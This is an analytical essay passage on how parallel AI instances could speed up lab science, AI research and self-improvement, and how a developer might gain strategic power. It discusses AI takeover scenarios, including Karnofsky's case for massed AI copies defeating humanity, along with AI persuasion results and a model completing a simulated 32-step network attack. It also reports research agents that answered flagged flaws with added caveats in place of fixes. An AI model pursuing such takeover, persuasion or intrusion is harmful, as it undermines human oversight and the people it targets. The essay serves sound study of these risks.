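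A later project used even fewer rounds. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and an automated laboratory at the company Molecule.one ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. A chemist running three a day would need more than nine years to match that. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the yield improved in 11 of the 14 reactions that chemists repeated by hand. The process took three months, from the first prompt to sharing the results with outside experts, although the laboratory also tested three other proposals in that time. Human chemists had chosen all four proposals from a shortlist.

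Some laboratories instead make each round very short. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system that makes light-emitting materials in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and used each result to choose the next, so a round took about six minutes. At that speed, a project could run hundreds of rounds and would have little need to run experiments in parallel. Few experiments in biology could work this way, because cells take hours to grow even in tiny droplets.

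Breakdowns also slow robotic laboratories. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that Berkeley's A-Lab, which makes new materials, gets through rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a spilled sample or a jammed rack can stop the work until a student logs in to fix the problem. The laboratory's best-known paper, which claimed dozens of new materials, later needed a correction after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

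### Factories, power and trials

Larger physical operations take longer, for a mixture of reasons.

| Operation | Time taken | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two vaccine doses and the wait before counting cases | 42 days | Biology |
| Monitoring for a full US vaccine licence | At least six months | Rules, partly based on biology |
| xAI's first Colossus data centre (2024) | 122 days | Capacity |
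| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona (2021–2024) | About three and a half years | Capacity and rules |
| Connecting a new power plant to a US grid (completed in 2023) | Nearly five years | Rules and capacity |

xAI built the data centre unusually quickly. It used an existing factory building and ran gas turbines on the site while it waited for more power from the grid. The company's figure of 122 days also leaves out the time other firms had spent making the chips.

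TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, started building in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. It had trouble finding enough skilled workers to install the equipment, a job AI-controlled robots might one day do. Physical limits matter more once a factory is running, because an advanced chip takes roughly three months to go through more than a thousand steps, many of which have to happen in order.

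The figure for power plants comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which measured the time from a plant's application for a connection to the start of commercial operation. This took less than two years in 2008. The physics of electricity has not changed since then, so the extra three years must come from longer queues, slower studies, equipment shortages and similar causes. AI instances could do many of the engineering studies at once, but they could not supply missing equipment such as transformers.

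### Three views of the limits

People disagree about how much these delays matter in the long run. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes a middle position in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He compares adding intelligence to an air force hiring more pilots, which doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He argues that even when intelligence is plentiful, progress can be limited by the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, the need for people's cooperation, and physical laws. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, which sets a minimum time for a project such as curing a cancer.

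Even so, AI for Less Suffering quotes the essay's prediction that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. A tenfold speedup would cut the 90-week project to nine weeks. Even if thinking took no time, the team would have to run four rounds instead of 30, or cut each two-week wait to about two days. Amodei's prediction therefore depends on AI systems improving the experiments as well as planning them. He expects this because a limit that is fixed in the short run may be overcome later, for example if researchers learn to test in a dish what they now have to test in animals. He also argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, which fits the calculation about how many cases a vaccine trial needs.

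Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slower change. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from *diffusion*, in which people and organisations start using those products widely. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, because developers have to collect evidence of safety gradually in the real world.

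The vaccine programme is some evidence against their argument, since companies and regulators shortened long-established procedures within months. But that took a pandemic and billions of dollars, and most innovations have neither. The argument is also strongest for an economy in which millions of separate organisations have to change. It applies less to a company or government that uses AI in its own laboratories and factories, although it may still depend on outside suppliers and regulators.

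In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that physical growth could be much faster. In their account, AI systems would first direct human workers, making them far more productive, and robots would then replace those workers. Robot factories could build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar think such an economy could double in size about once a year even with current physical technology, which would make it about a thousand times larger in ten years.

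Long construction times do not rule this out. If a factory takes L years to build, and total capacity grows m-fold in that time, the doubling time is

L / log₂ m

If a factory takes three and a half years to build, capacity can double every 14 months if it grows eightfold in that time, but only every three and a half years if it grows twofold. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much new equipment each factory can produce, and whether every necessary input can grow as fast as the robots. If one input, such as advanced chips or building permits, grows more slowly, it will eventually hold back the rest. Nobody has yet run an economy like this, so there is little direct evidence about how much capacity would grow in the time it takes to build a factory.

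### Ways to shorten the wait

Someone who expects fast progress can reply that all these delays come from current methods. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter asks how anyone can be confident that most of Amodei's bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The objection is fair, and resembles the point that a problem can look serial because people know only a serial method. But it gives no reason to expect a way around any particular bottleneck, and the main suggestions work better for some delays than for others.

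Simulation can replace a round of experiments if researchers already understand the system well enough. Earlier results can sometimes do so too. One vaccine company already had more than ten animal safety studies of vaccines made with the same technology, and considered new ones unnecessary.

However, even a well-informed model often makes wrong predictions about living things. Researchers in Sweden and Britain gave an AI system nearly 60,000 facts about yeast, and it produced 1,933 testable predictions about how amino acids affect the yeast's response to chemical stress. *Учёные запустили ИИ-лабораторию* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed some predictions but not others. The system predicted that the amino acid lysine would make yeast less tolerant of high sugar levels, but in the experiment lysine clearly protected the cells. The yeast cultures for this test took about 20 hours to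 grow.

Better experiments can shorten each round by measuring something that appears earlier. By July, researchers had evaluated results from 45 volunteers in Moderna's phase 1 study, and all of them had produced antibodies that could block the virus. That was months before anyone knew how many infections the vaccine prevented. If regulators had already known how closely antibodies tracked protection, they might have relied on them instead of waiting for infections. Learning this for a new disease usually requires at least one slow trial, but trials of later vaccines can then use the faster measure.

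More equipment helps most where ideas are waiting for tests. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that algorithms already propose new materials faster than laboratories can make and measure them, so more AI instances that only propose materials would lengthen the queue of untested ones. New machines could shorten it, but they take time to build and install. Moderna began building its American factory in 2016, four years before it needed to make a COVID-19 vaccine there. A company with equally good scientists but no factory would have had to build one first or find a partner with the capacity.

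## Does AI research divide well enough to accelerate itself?

Most AI experiments are computer programs, so AI researchers rarely have to wait for physical processes such as cell growth. The models they build can also do research. If many instances found ways to make the next model more capable or less expensive to run, their developer could replace them with better instances, or with more of them, and progress might keep getting faster. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prediction that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms. Whether that many researchers could do so depends on how much each additional instance adds to progress.

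### Duplicated effort

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a simple version,

growth rate of A = c × L^λ / A^β

Here A is *algorithmic efficiency*, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. L is research labour, c is a constant, and β reflects how much harder improvements become as A rises. The exponent λ reflects how effectively many researchers can work in parallel. A thousand times as much labour makes progress a thousand times as fast if λ = 1, but only about 32 times as fast if λ = 0.5.

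*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", because a value below 1 means that parallel researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Suppose 1,000 instances each pick one of 1,000 promising ideas at random. They will test about 632 different ideas, and the other 368 tests will be repeats. Ten thousand instances would test nearly all 1,000 ideas, which is only about 1.6 times as many with ten times the instances. A shared list of claimed ideas would prevent the repeats, but any instances beyond the first 1,000 would have to work on less promising ideas.

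There is little direct evidence on the size of λ. Forecasters have used values such as 0.7, which means that doubling the labour makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Historical data mostly reveal the ratio λ/β. When efficiency and research inputs both grow at steady rates, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1.

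That fits λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 equally well, but the two cases differ if labour suddenly increases. If labour jumped a thousandfold and stayed there, making algorithms a thousand times as efficient would take about 11 months in the first case and 21 months in the second, compared with 6.3 years at the old pace.

The ratio also determines whether AI research could accelerate itself. If instances do all the research and their number grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^λ/A^β, which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Research could therefore accelerate despite duplicated effort, as long as improvements don't become harder to find too quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

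Estimates based on human researchers could be too high or too low for AI copies. Rival companies repeat each other's experiments because they keep results secret, and a field that grows quickly may have to hire less able people. A developer's own instances can avoid both problems because they can share every result and are all equally able. But copies tend to have the same ideas, so they may duplicate each other's thinking more than people do.

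The penalty applies to the number of researchers, not their speed. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many instances, each working ten times as fast, would count as 100 times the original labour (10 × 100^0.5). A thousand times as many instances at the original speed would count as about 32 times the original labour (1000^0.5).

### Computing power as a second input

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, each researcher will have a thousandth as much computing power.

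Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Let K be computing power and L labour, both starting at 1. If they have equal weights and σ is one half, research effort is

F = 2KL/(K + L)

With K fixed at 1, F approaches 2 as L grows, so unlimited labour can at most double progress. The limit depends heavily on σ. The table keeps the equal weights and ignores duplicated effort.

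| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can easily replace labour.

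Their first version gave σ = 2.58, which means that a tenfold rise in salaries relative to the price of computing goes with about 380 times as much computing per employee. The second version, which counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the number of these experiments also grew.

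In the first version, companies bought more computing because it was a bargain. In the second, they had to make the same purchases because their models were growing and each realistic experiment cost more. Both trends ran through the whole period, and Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, to tell them apart.

The data were also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. As a result, the second version's estimate of σ depends only on changes in headcount. They acknowledge that this version could be badly wrong if the true share changed over time. The first version's σ is sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When they used another method, it fell to 0.89, which would limit the gain from unlimited labour to roughly 300-fold with equal weights.

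A controlled experiment would be more informative. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in such experiments because it would cost less than human labour.

### Is the bottleneck weaker than it looks?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems keep accelerating progress in AI algorithms without additional hardware. He nevertheless thinks the bottleneck is weaker than it looks.

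One reason to agree with him is that researchers with plenty of time can get more out of the same chips by designing experiments more carefully, stopping failing ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. Better algorithms also let the same chips train more models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu reply that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments at the frontier, because the frontier models that researchers want to imitate improve at the same rate.

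Another argument is that the twofold limit depends on the starting point. Imagine a company with as many chips as a leading developer but only one researcher, Bob. If the company assumed equal weights and σ = 0.5 for its own situation, it would conclude that adding researchers could never more than double Bob's rate of progress. But a leading developer with thousands of researchers surely progresses far more than twice as fast as Bob. Today's developers might be making the same mistake if they are much shorter of good researchers than of chips.

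But developers, unlike Bob's company, can choose how to divide their money between researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies spend efficiently, that suggests a weight of two thirds for computing, and with σ = 0.5 the limit would be only 1.5. The salary share would understate the importance of labour if companies can't find as many good researchers as they want at current salaries.

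Even without a fixed limit, the need for computing could stop the feedback. Ho and Whitfill consider the case σ = 1 with a weight of about two thirds for computing. Their growth rates imply a ratio λ/β of about 0.96 if labour and computing grow together. If only labour grows, its effect is a third as large, or about 0.32, which is well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Waiting for a model to train

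Instances of a new model can't help with research until the model has finished training, however well the research divides. Suppose each new model takes three months of research and three months of training. If instances made the research ten times as fast, a new model would still take 3.3 months, so the pace would rise only 1.8-fold. Training runs limit the pace in the same way as rounds of laboratory experiments. Adding chips shortens a training run only until its batches reach the critical size.

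Whitfill and Wu report that Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve discovered improvements that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. Developers can use such improvements in the next training run whether or not AlphaEvolve itself improves.

Small experiments can shorten the research stage. If runs with a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicted full-size results, a developer could test 1,000 ideas with the computing power needed for one full-size run. Each small run would also finish sooner because it needs fewer sequential updates.

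However, some improvements matter much more in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. Small tests could miss such improvements, and a developer with a fixed supply of chips could eventually run out of improvements that work at the scale those chips allow. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips. If the supply were fixed, instances might look for methods suited to that supply and find them.

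Choosing better ideas would also reduce the number of experiments needed. If one idea in 20 works, a team needs an average of 20 tests per success. Raising the rate to one in five would produce as many successes as quadrupling the computing power. Anthropic has compared Claude's research decisions with human researchers' decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own model, and making one good decision is much easier than directing a whole project.

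### What AI had automated by 2026

Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development is also a self-report. The share was below 1% in February 2026, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, and by August more than 90% of the work was at least at the "collaborates" level, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. To calculate this, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude rated how automated it was. Copies of one model may share a tendency to overrate their own contribution.

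The rating measures who does the work, not how much sooner it is finished. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, extra instances can't make up for a shortage of work on tasks that only humans can do. More capable AI can help by reducing the number of those tasks.

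Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questioned using staff surveys for such judgements, because people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. It also warned that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

METR's October assessment, which put Anthropic's pace at about double the earlier rate, is newer and depends less on the company's judgement. Globaia reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers. On that guess, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If AI also made staff four times as productive, as the median respondent in Anthropic's survey believed, the exponent relating labour to progress would be about 0.4. If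 the true gain was only 2.5 times, it would be about 0.6. Both exponents reflect the shortage of computing power as well as duplicated effort, so they are not estimates of λ alone.

Outside researchers have found that agents still struggle with projects that have no automatic score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days per project, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them two and one out of six.

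More instances would probably not have rescued these projects. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

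The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two projects are also a very small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with newer models, which may well do better.

Agents already beat experts on some research tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model faster. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this could speed up progress only temporarily. For example, agents might be able to improve only one of two training processes that each use half the computing power. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient.

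Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the overall feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their assumptions, doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points. For the acceleration to continue without more chips or staff, that gain would have to double research effort again, so each point would have to raise research effort by roughly 15%.

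Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point, assuming that Claude added nothing to engineers' productivity in February 2025 and made them four times as productive 16 points later. At that rate, an initial doubling of research effort would lead to another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 doublings. The feedback would die out with efficiency at almost five times its starting level, compared with twice that level without the feedback. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

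The figure could be lower than 9%, because the fourfold gain is self-reported and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high, and because labour is only one input to research. It could also be higher for the newest models, since 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which developers can spend on more chips. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and companies have not published how much of their research spending goes on running AI instances.

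## Does gaining a strategic advantage depend on parallel labour or serial insight?

Automating AI research would give a developer more or better AI instances, but the developer would still have to turn them into power over its rivals. Writers disagree about whether this would mainly require huge numbers of instances, faster or deeper thinking, or resources and cooperation that thinking can't quickly supply.

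### Numbers, speed, depth and resources

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far exceed human intelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. A *quality superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Running a million instances of a human-level model would be an attempt to build a collective superintelligence.

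Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, summarises Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence is best at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large enough group of ordinary minds could design a faster one. In a contest, however, rivals can act while this is happening.

Grace also prefers speed to numbers, because a faster mind can speed up a chain of tasks that a group couldn't divide among its members. She notes that a group may have more varied knowledge, but copies of one model mostly lack this advantage. She doesn't consider price or the limits on how fast one instance can run.

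In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI systems could gain a strategic advantage through numbers alone. He assumes only that an AI system can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. From published estimates of what such a system would cost to train and run, he calculates that its creator could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 10,000 times the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform in August 2026. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

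He asks readers to suppose that the AI systems coordinate with each other, so he doesn't address how difficult that would be. He also pits all AI systems against all humans. He accepts that a balance of power between companies and governments is a reasonable objection to many AI scenarios, but thinks it fails if the AI systems on every side join forces. A single developer whose rivals also have AI can't rely on that reply. It would need more or better instances than its rivals.

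Adding researchers may also achieve less than Karnofsky expects. A commenter on Grace's notes claims that science produces no more significant advances than it did in 1800, despite having perhaps a thousand times as many scientists. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. The comment is weak evidence because it doesn't include its data, but diminishing returns from adding scientists or a shortage of easy discoveries would also limit what several hundred million copies could discover.

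Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ranks the options as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". Given a fixed amount of computing power, he would build larger, faster or better-designed minds before building more of them. His best-known reason is that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He also values short reinvestment cycles. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies about 6,300-fold in a year, which beats an investment that returns 100-fold once a year. He therefore expects an AI system to improve its own code before it builds chip factories, though the calculation assumes that the hourly gains don't shrink.

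Yudkowsky admits that his comparison of bigger brains with extra researchers involves "considerable handwaving". The chimpanzee analogy may also mislead, because the AI instances can already do expert work and write down what they learn. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, draw almost the opposite lesson from chimpanzees. They think humans pulled ahead largely by passing on knowledge, and that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more to build on, not because he was cleverer. They add that once a computing system passes a certain threshold of complexity, it can carry out any computation, given enough parts. That is true, but a system of simple parts might need a million years for a calculation that a fast processor finishes in a day.

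Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that superior planning would let an AI system take over. They expect its opponents to be humans who have institutions, property and weapons, and who use AI for engineering, security and other short-term tasks. If AI improves mainly through more computing power, a system would need to acquire hardware to improve itself, and others could refuse to sell it. In a contest between two developers, both sides would be humans with AI assistance. If neither gains much from better long-term plans, the outcome would depend more on engineering and production, where extra labour and equipment help.

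### What a contest for power consists of

The evidence on mathematics, software and laboratories suggests how well the main parts of such a contest would divide.

| Function | Main dependence between its parts | What limits the pace | How well people can check the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Pooled, until someone combines the findings | Access to sources | Fairly well, if independent sources agree |
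| Research | Pooled within a round, sequential between rounds | Experiments and computing power | Well, if there is a proof or a reliable test |
| Persuasion | Pooled across separate people | People's attention | Quickly for opinions, slowly for lasting support |
| Cyber operations | Sequential within an operation | Defenders' detection and repairs | Well for access, poorly for whether anyone noticed |
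| Production and logistics | Sequential | Construction, materials and transport | Well, by counting and inspecting goods |
| Alliances | Reciprocal | Partners' decisions and trust | Poorly, until a partner has to make a sacrifice |
| Overall strategy and timing | Reciprocal with all the others | Rivals' moves | Poorly, and often only once |

AI instances can typically divide up the work of talking to a million voters and do it independently, but persuading one minister means adapting to each of the minister's answers. A promise to one ally also changes what a government can offer the next, so teams negotiating separate treaties usually have to consult each other.

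Most of the labour is probably in the upper rows, where the work divides fairly well. In the last two rows, the parts of the work are closely linked and the results are hard to judge. A developer would gain little from a million grand strategies that it couldn't reliably compare, though it could use extra instances to look for flaws in a few of them.

### Persuasion, one conversation at a time

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI performs one of these functions, persuasion. In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems or humans tried to change people's opinions or get them to donate money. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further on a 100-point scale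 than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. That tie gives some support to Barak and Edelman, who compare manipulation to getting a dog to give up a bone, where extra intelligence soon stops helping. But the result also gives some support to the other side, because in practice an AI system does not have to write that slowly.

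Separate conversations are easy to run in parallel. A million instances could hold a million conversations in the 14 minutes that one typically took, although this would take about 233,000 hours of people's time. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, compared with about 7 pence more for professional canvassers.

A political campaign needs more than an immediate change of opinion after a chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. A campaign has to reach people who don't want to listen, keep their support and adjust its message as events change. If both sides use equally persuasive AI, their efforts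 may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, since they can decide which positions the models can be used to argue for.

### A chain of 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested work with the opposite structure. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, from initial exploration to complete control. The institute estimates that it would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts.

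Small differences in reliability per step become large differences over a long chain. If every step were equally hard, finishing 32 steps 30% of the time would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require about 98.4%. The chance of finishing a 100-step chain would be about 2% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one. Real steps vary in difficulty and ten attempts is a small sample, but the calculation shows why better models can help more on a long chain than on a single task.

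Five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But on a defended network, one failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the others.

The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. The institute therefore can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Even a successful attack on such a system would be a small part of a campaign. Someone would still have to decide whether the attack was worth its consequences and what to do once the victim responded. Neither the persuasion study nor the simulation included a rival trying to undo the result.

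### Does better strategy keep paying?

Barak and Edelman expect diminishing returns from strategic ability because large societies are chaotic. Small unknowns grow until even an excellent planner can't predict better than a simple rule of thumb. Suppose a planner's errors in predicting a rival double every month. The planner's forecasts stay useful for

d × log₂(E/e)

where d is the doubling time, e is the error at the start and E is the largest error the plan can tolerate. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds about ten months, and making it a million times smaller adds about 20. Politics does not follow such a neat formula, but under these assumptions even an enormous improvement in analysis extends the forecast by less than two years.

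Barak and Edelman also cite ability tests that the Swedish army gave to young men. Those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above average but earned a third as much. Barak and Edelman suggest that jobs with longer planning horizons need less of this ability. The evidence is weak, because companies also choose leaders for other qualities, and we can infer little from human scores about minds far outside the human range.

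A good strategist can cope with uncertainty by keeping options open and revising the plan each week, but this works less well for commitments that take years. A company that starts a chip factory today has to guess what it will need in about three and a half years. A few extra months of foresight might also be enough to win if no rival has them.

Researchers could test this by giving one model different amounts of thinking time to forecast events a week, a month, a year and three years ahead. If extra thinking time stopped improving forecasts beyond a few months ahead, that would support Barak and Edelman. Planning involves more than forecasting, so researchers would also need long games with many players and hidden information, to see whether the side with more thinking time keeps winning more often as its advantage grows. Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares a company run entirely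 by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers. Running it for real would take years and require dozens of companies to separate skill from luck.

### Does serial thought limit a faster thinker?

AI might still provide an advantage on reasoning that can't be divided among instances, if each instance reasons faster than a person. In the persuasion study, elite debaters took an average of 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI systems sent an average of 294 words after a delay of less than a second. If a plan takes a person 1,000 hours of continuous thought, an instance that thinks 30 times as fast could finish it in about 33 hours. Serial work would then favour the AI's owner over rivals without AI.

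However, writing speed exaggerates how much faster AI thinks than people do. Yudkowsky points out that a processor performs billions of operations a second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing. But a language model uses a vast number of operations for every word, and a difficult problem can take many words. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find their Navier–Stokes proof, though that was still very fast for a problem mathematicians had worked on for decades.

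Speed gives no advantage against a rival who runs the same model on the same chips. It might not help with the hardest insights either, if Yudkowsky is right that quality of thought matters most. For example, a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times as fast would presumably not discover calculus.

A useful experiment would give the same planning problems, with the same deadline, to one normal instance, one faster instance, many normal instances and a team of human experts. If the faster instance did much better than the many normal instances, the problems would involve a lot of serial thought. Developers could also record how much of a real project's elapsed time is spent on thinking that has to happen in order. At Anthropic, where most delays come from waiting for people, thinking speed may matter less than how quickly people reply.

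### Can anyone prepare for an opponent's reactions?

Spare instances can prepare responses before a rival moves, but only to moves that someone has foreseen. Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop run by Target, a large American chain. An employee can react immediately, but the company's wider intelligence helps only through training and procedures that may have taken months to develop. A developer could prepare far more procedures than Target. But its rivals have a reason to look for moves that no procedure covers, and each such move would force the people or instances in charge to work out a new response.

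The number of these interruptions depends partly on when rivals notice what is happening. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people may go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. If rivals react only at the end, a developer can do most of its preparation in one long round, and a large workforce would be very valuable. If they watch closely and respond every week, the developer has to change its plans every week, and much of its advance work will be wasted.

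Rivals don't always need to keep up with each move. Barak and Edelman recommend prevention, such as using AI to write software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, and deterrence, which means ensuring that attackers would lose more than they could gain. Both can work against a plan that nobody predicted. But defenders have to put them in place beforehand, and a proof protects only against the kinds of attack it covers.

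War games could help settle this. Teams of ten, 1,000 and 100,000 instances would write their responses before the game, and skilled opponents would win money for surprising them. Researchers would then measure the share of the opponents' moves for which a prepared response worked. If that share approached 100% as the teams grew, parallel labour could replace much of the later thinking. If it levelled off at 60%, for example, new rounds of thinking would be unavoidable. Even a high share might be misleading, because the rules of a game exclude many moves open to a real opponent.

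### A small core and a large workforce

Suppose a developer's campaign has ten cycles. In each cycle, a strategic core of five instances spends one day deciding what to do next, and then the other instances do 9,000 instance-days of research, analysis and drafting, work that can be divided perfectly among them. The core does less than 0.1% of the labour.

| Other instances | Core's thinking (days) | Divisible work (days) | Total (days) | Core's share of elapsed time | Time saved by doubling the workforce | Time saved by doubling the core's speed |
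|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% | 45% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 53% | 24% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 92% | 4% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 99% | 0.4% | 50% |

A developer with 1,000 other instances gains more from adding instances, but at 100,000 it gains more from a serial core that runs faster or needs fewer cycles. The two improvements help equally when the core takes up half the elapsed time. People who disagree about whether parallel labour or serial insight matters more could therefore both be right, but about different stages of the same campaign.

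If the developer also has to wait five days in each cycle to see how allies and rivals respond, the campaign takes about 60 days with a million instances. Even a core that thought instantly would shorten it only to about 50 days. The developer would then gain most by finding a plan that needed fewer responses from other people.

A decisive advantage depends on the winner's lead over its competitors as well as its speed. Without the waits, a developer with a million instances would beat a rival with 100,000 and an equally fast core by only about 19 hours. If the smaller rival's core were twice as fast, the rival would finish in 5.9 days and win by more than four days. The waits would lengthen both campaigns equally and leave these gaps unchanged.

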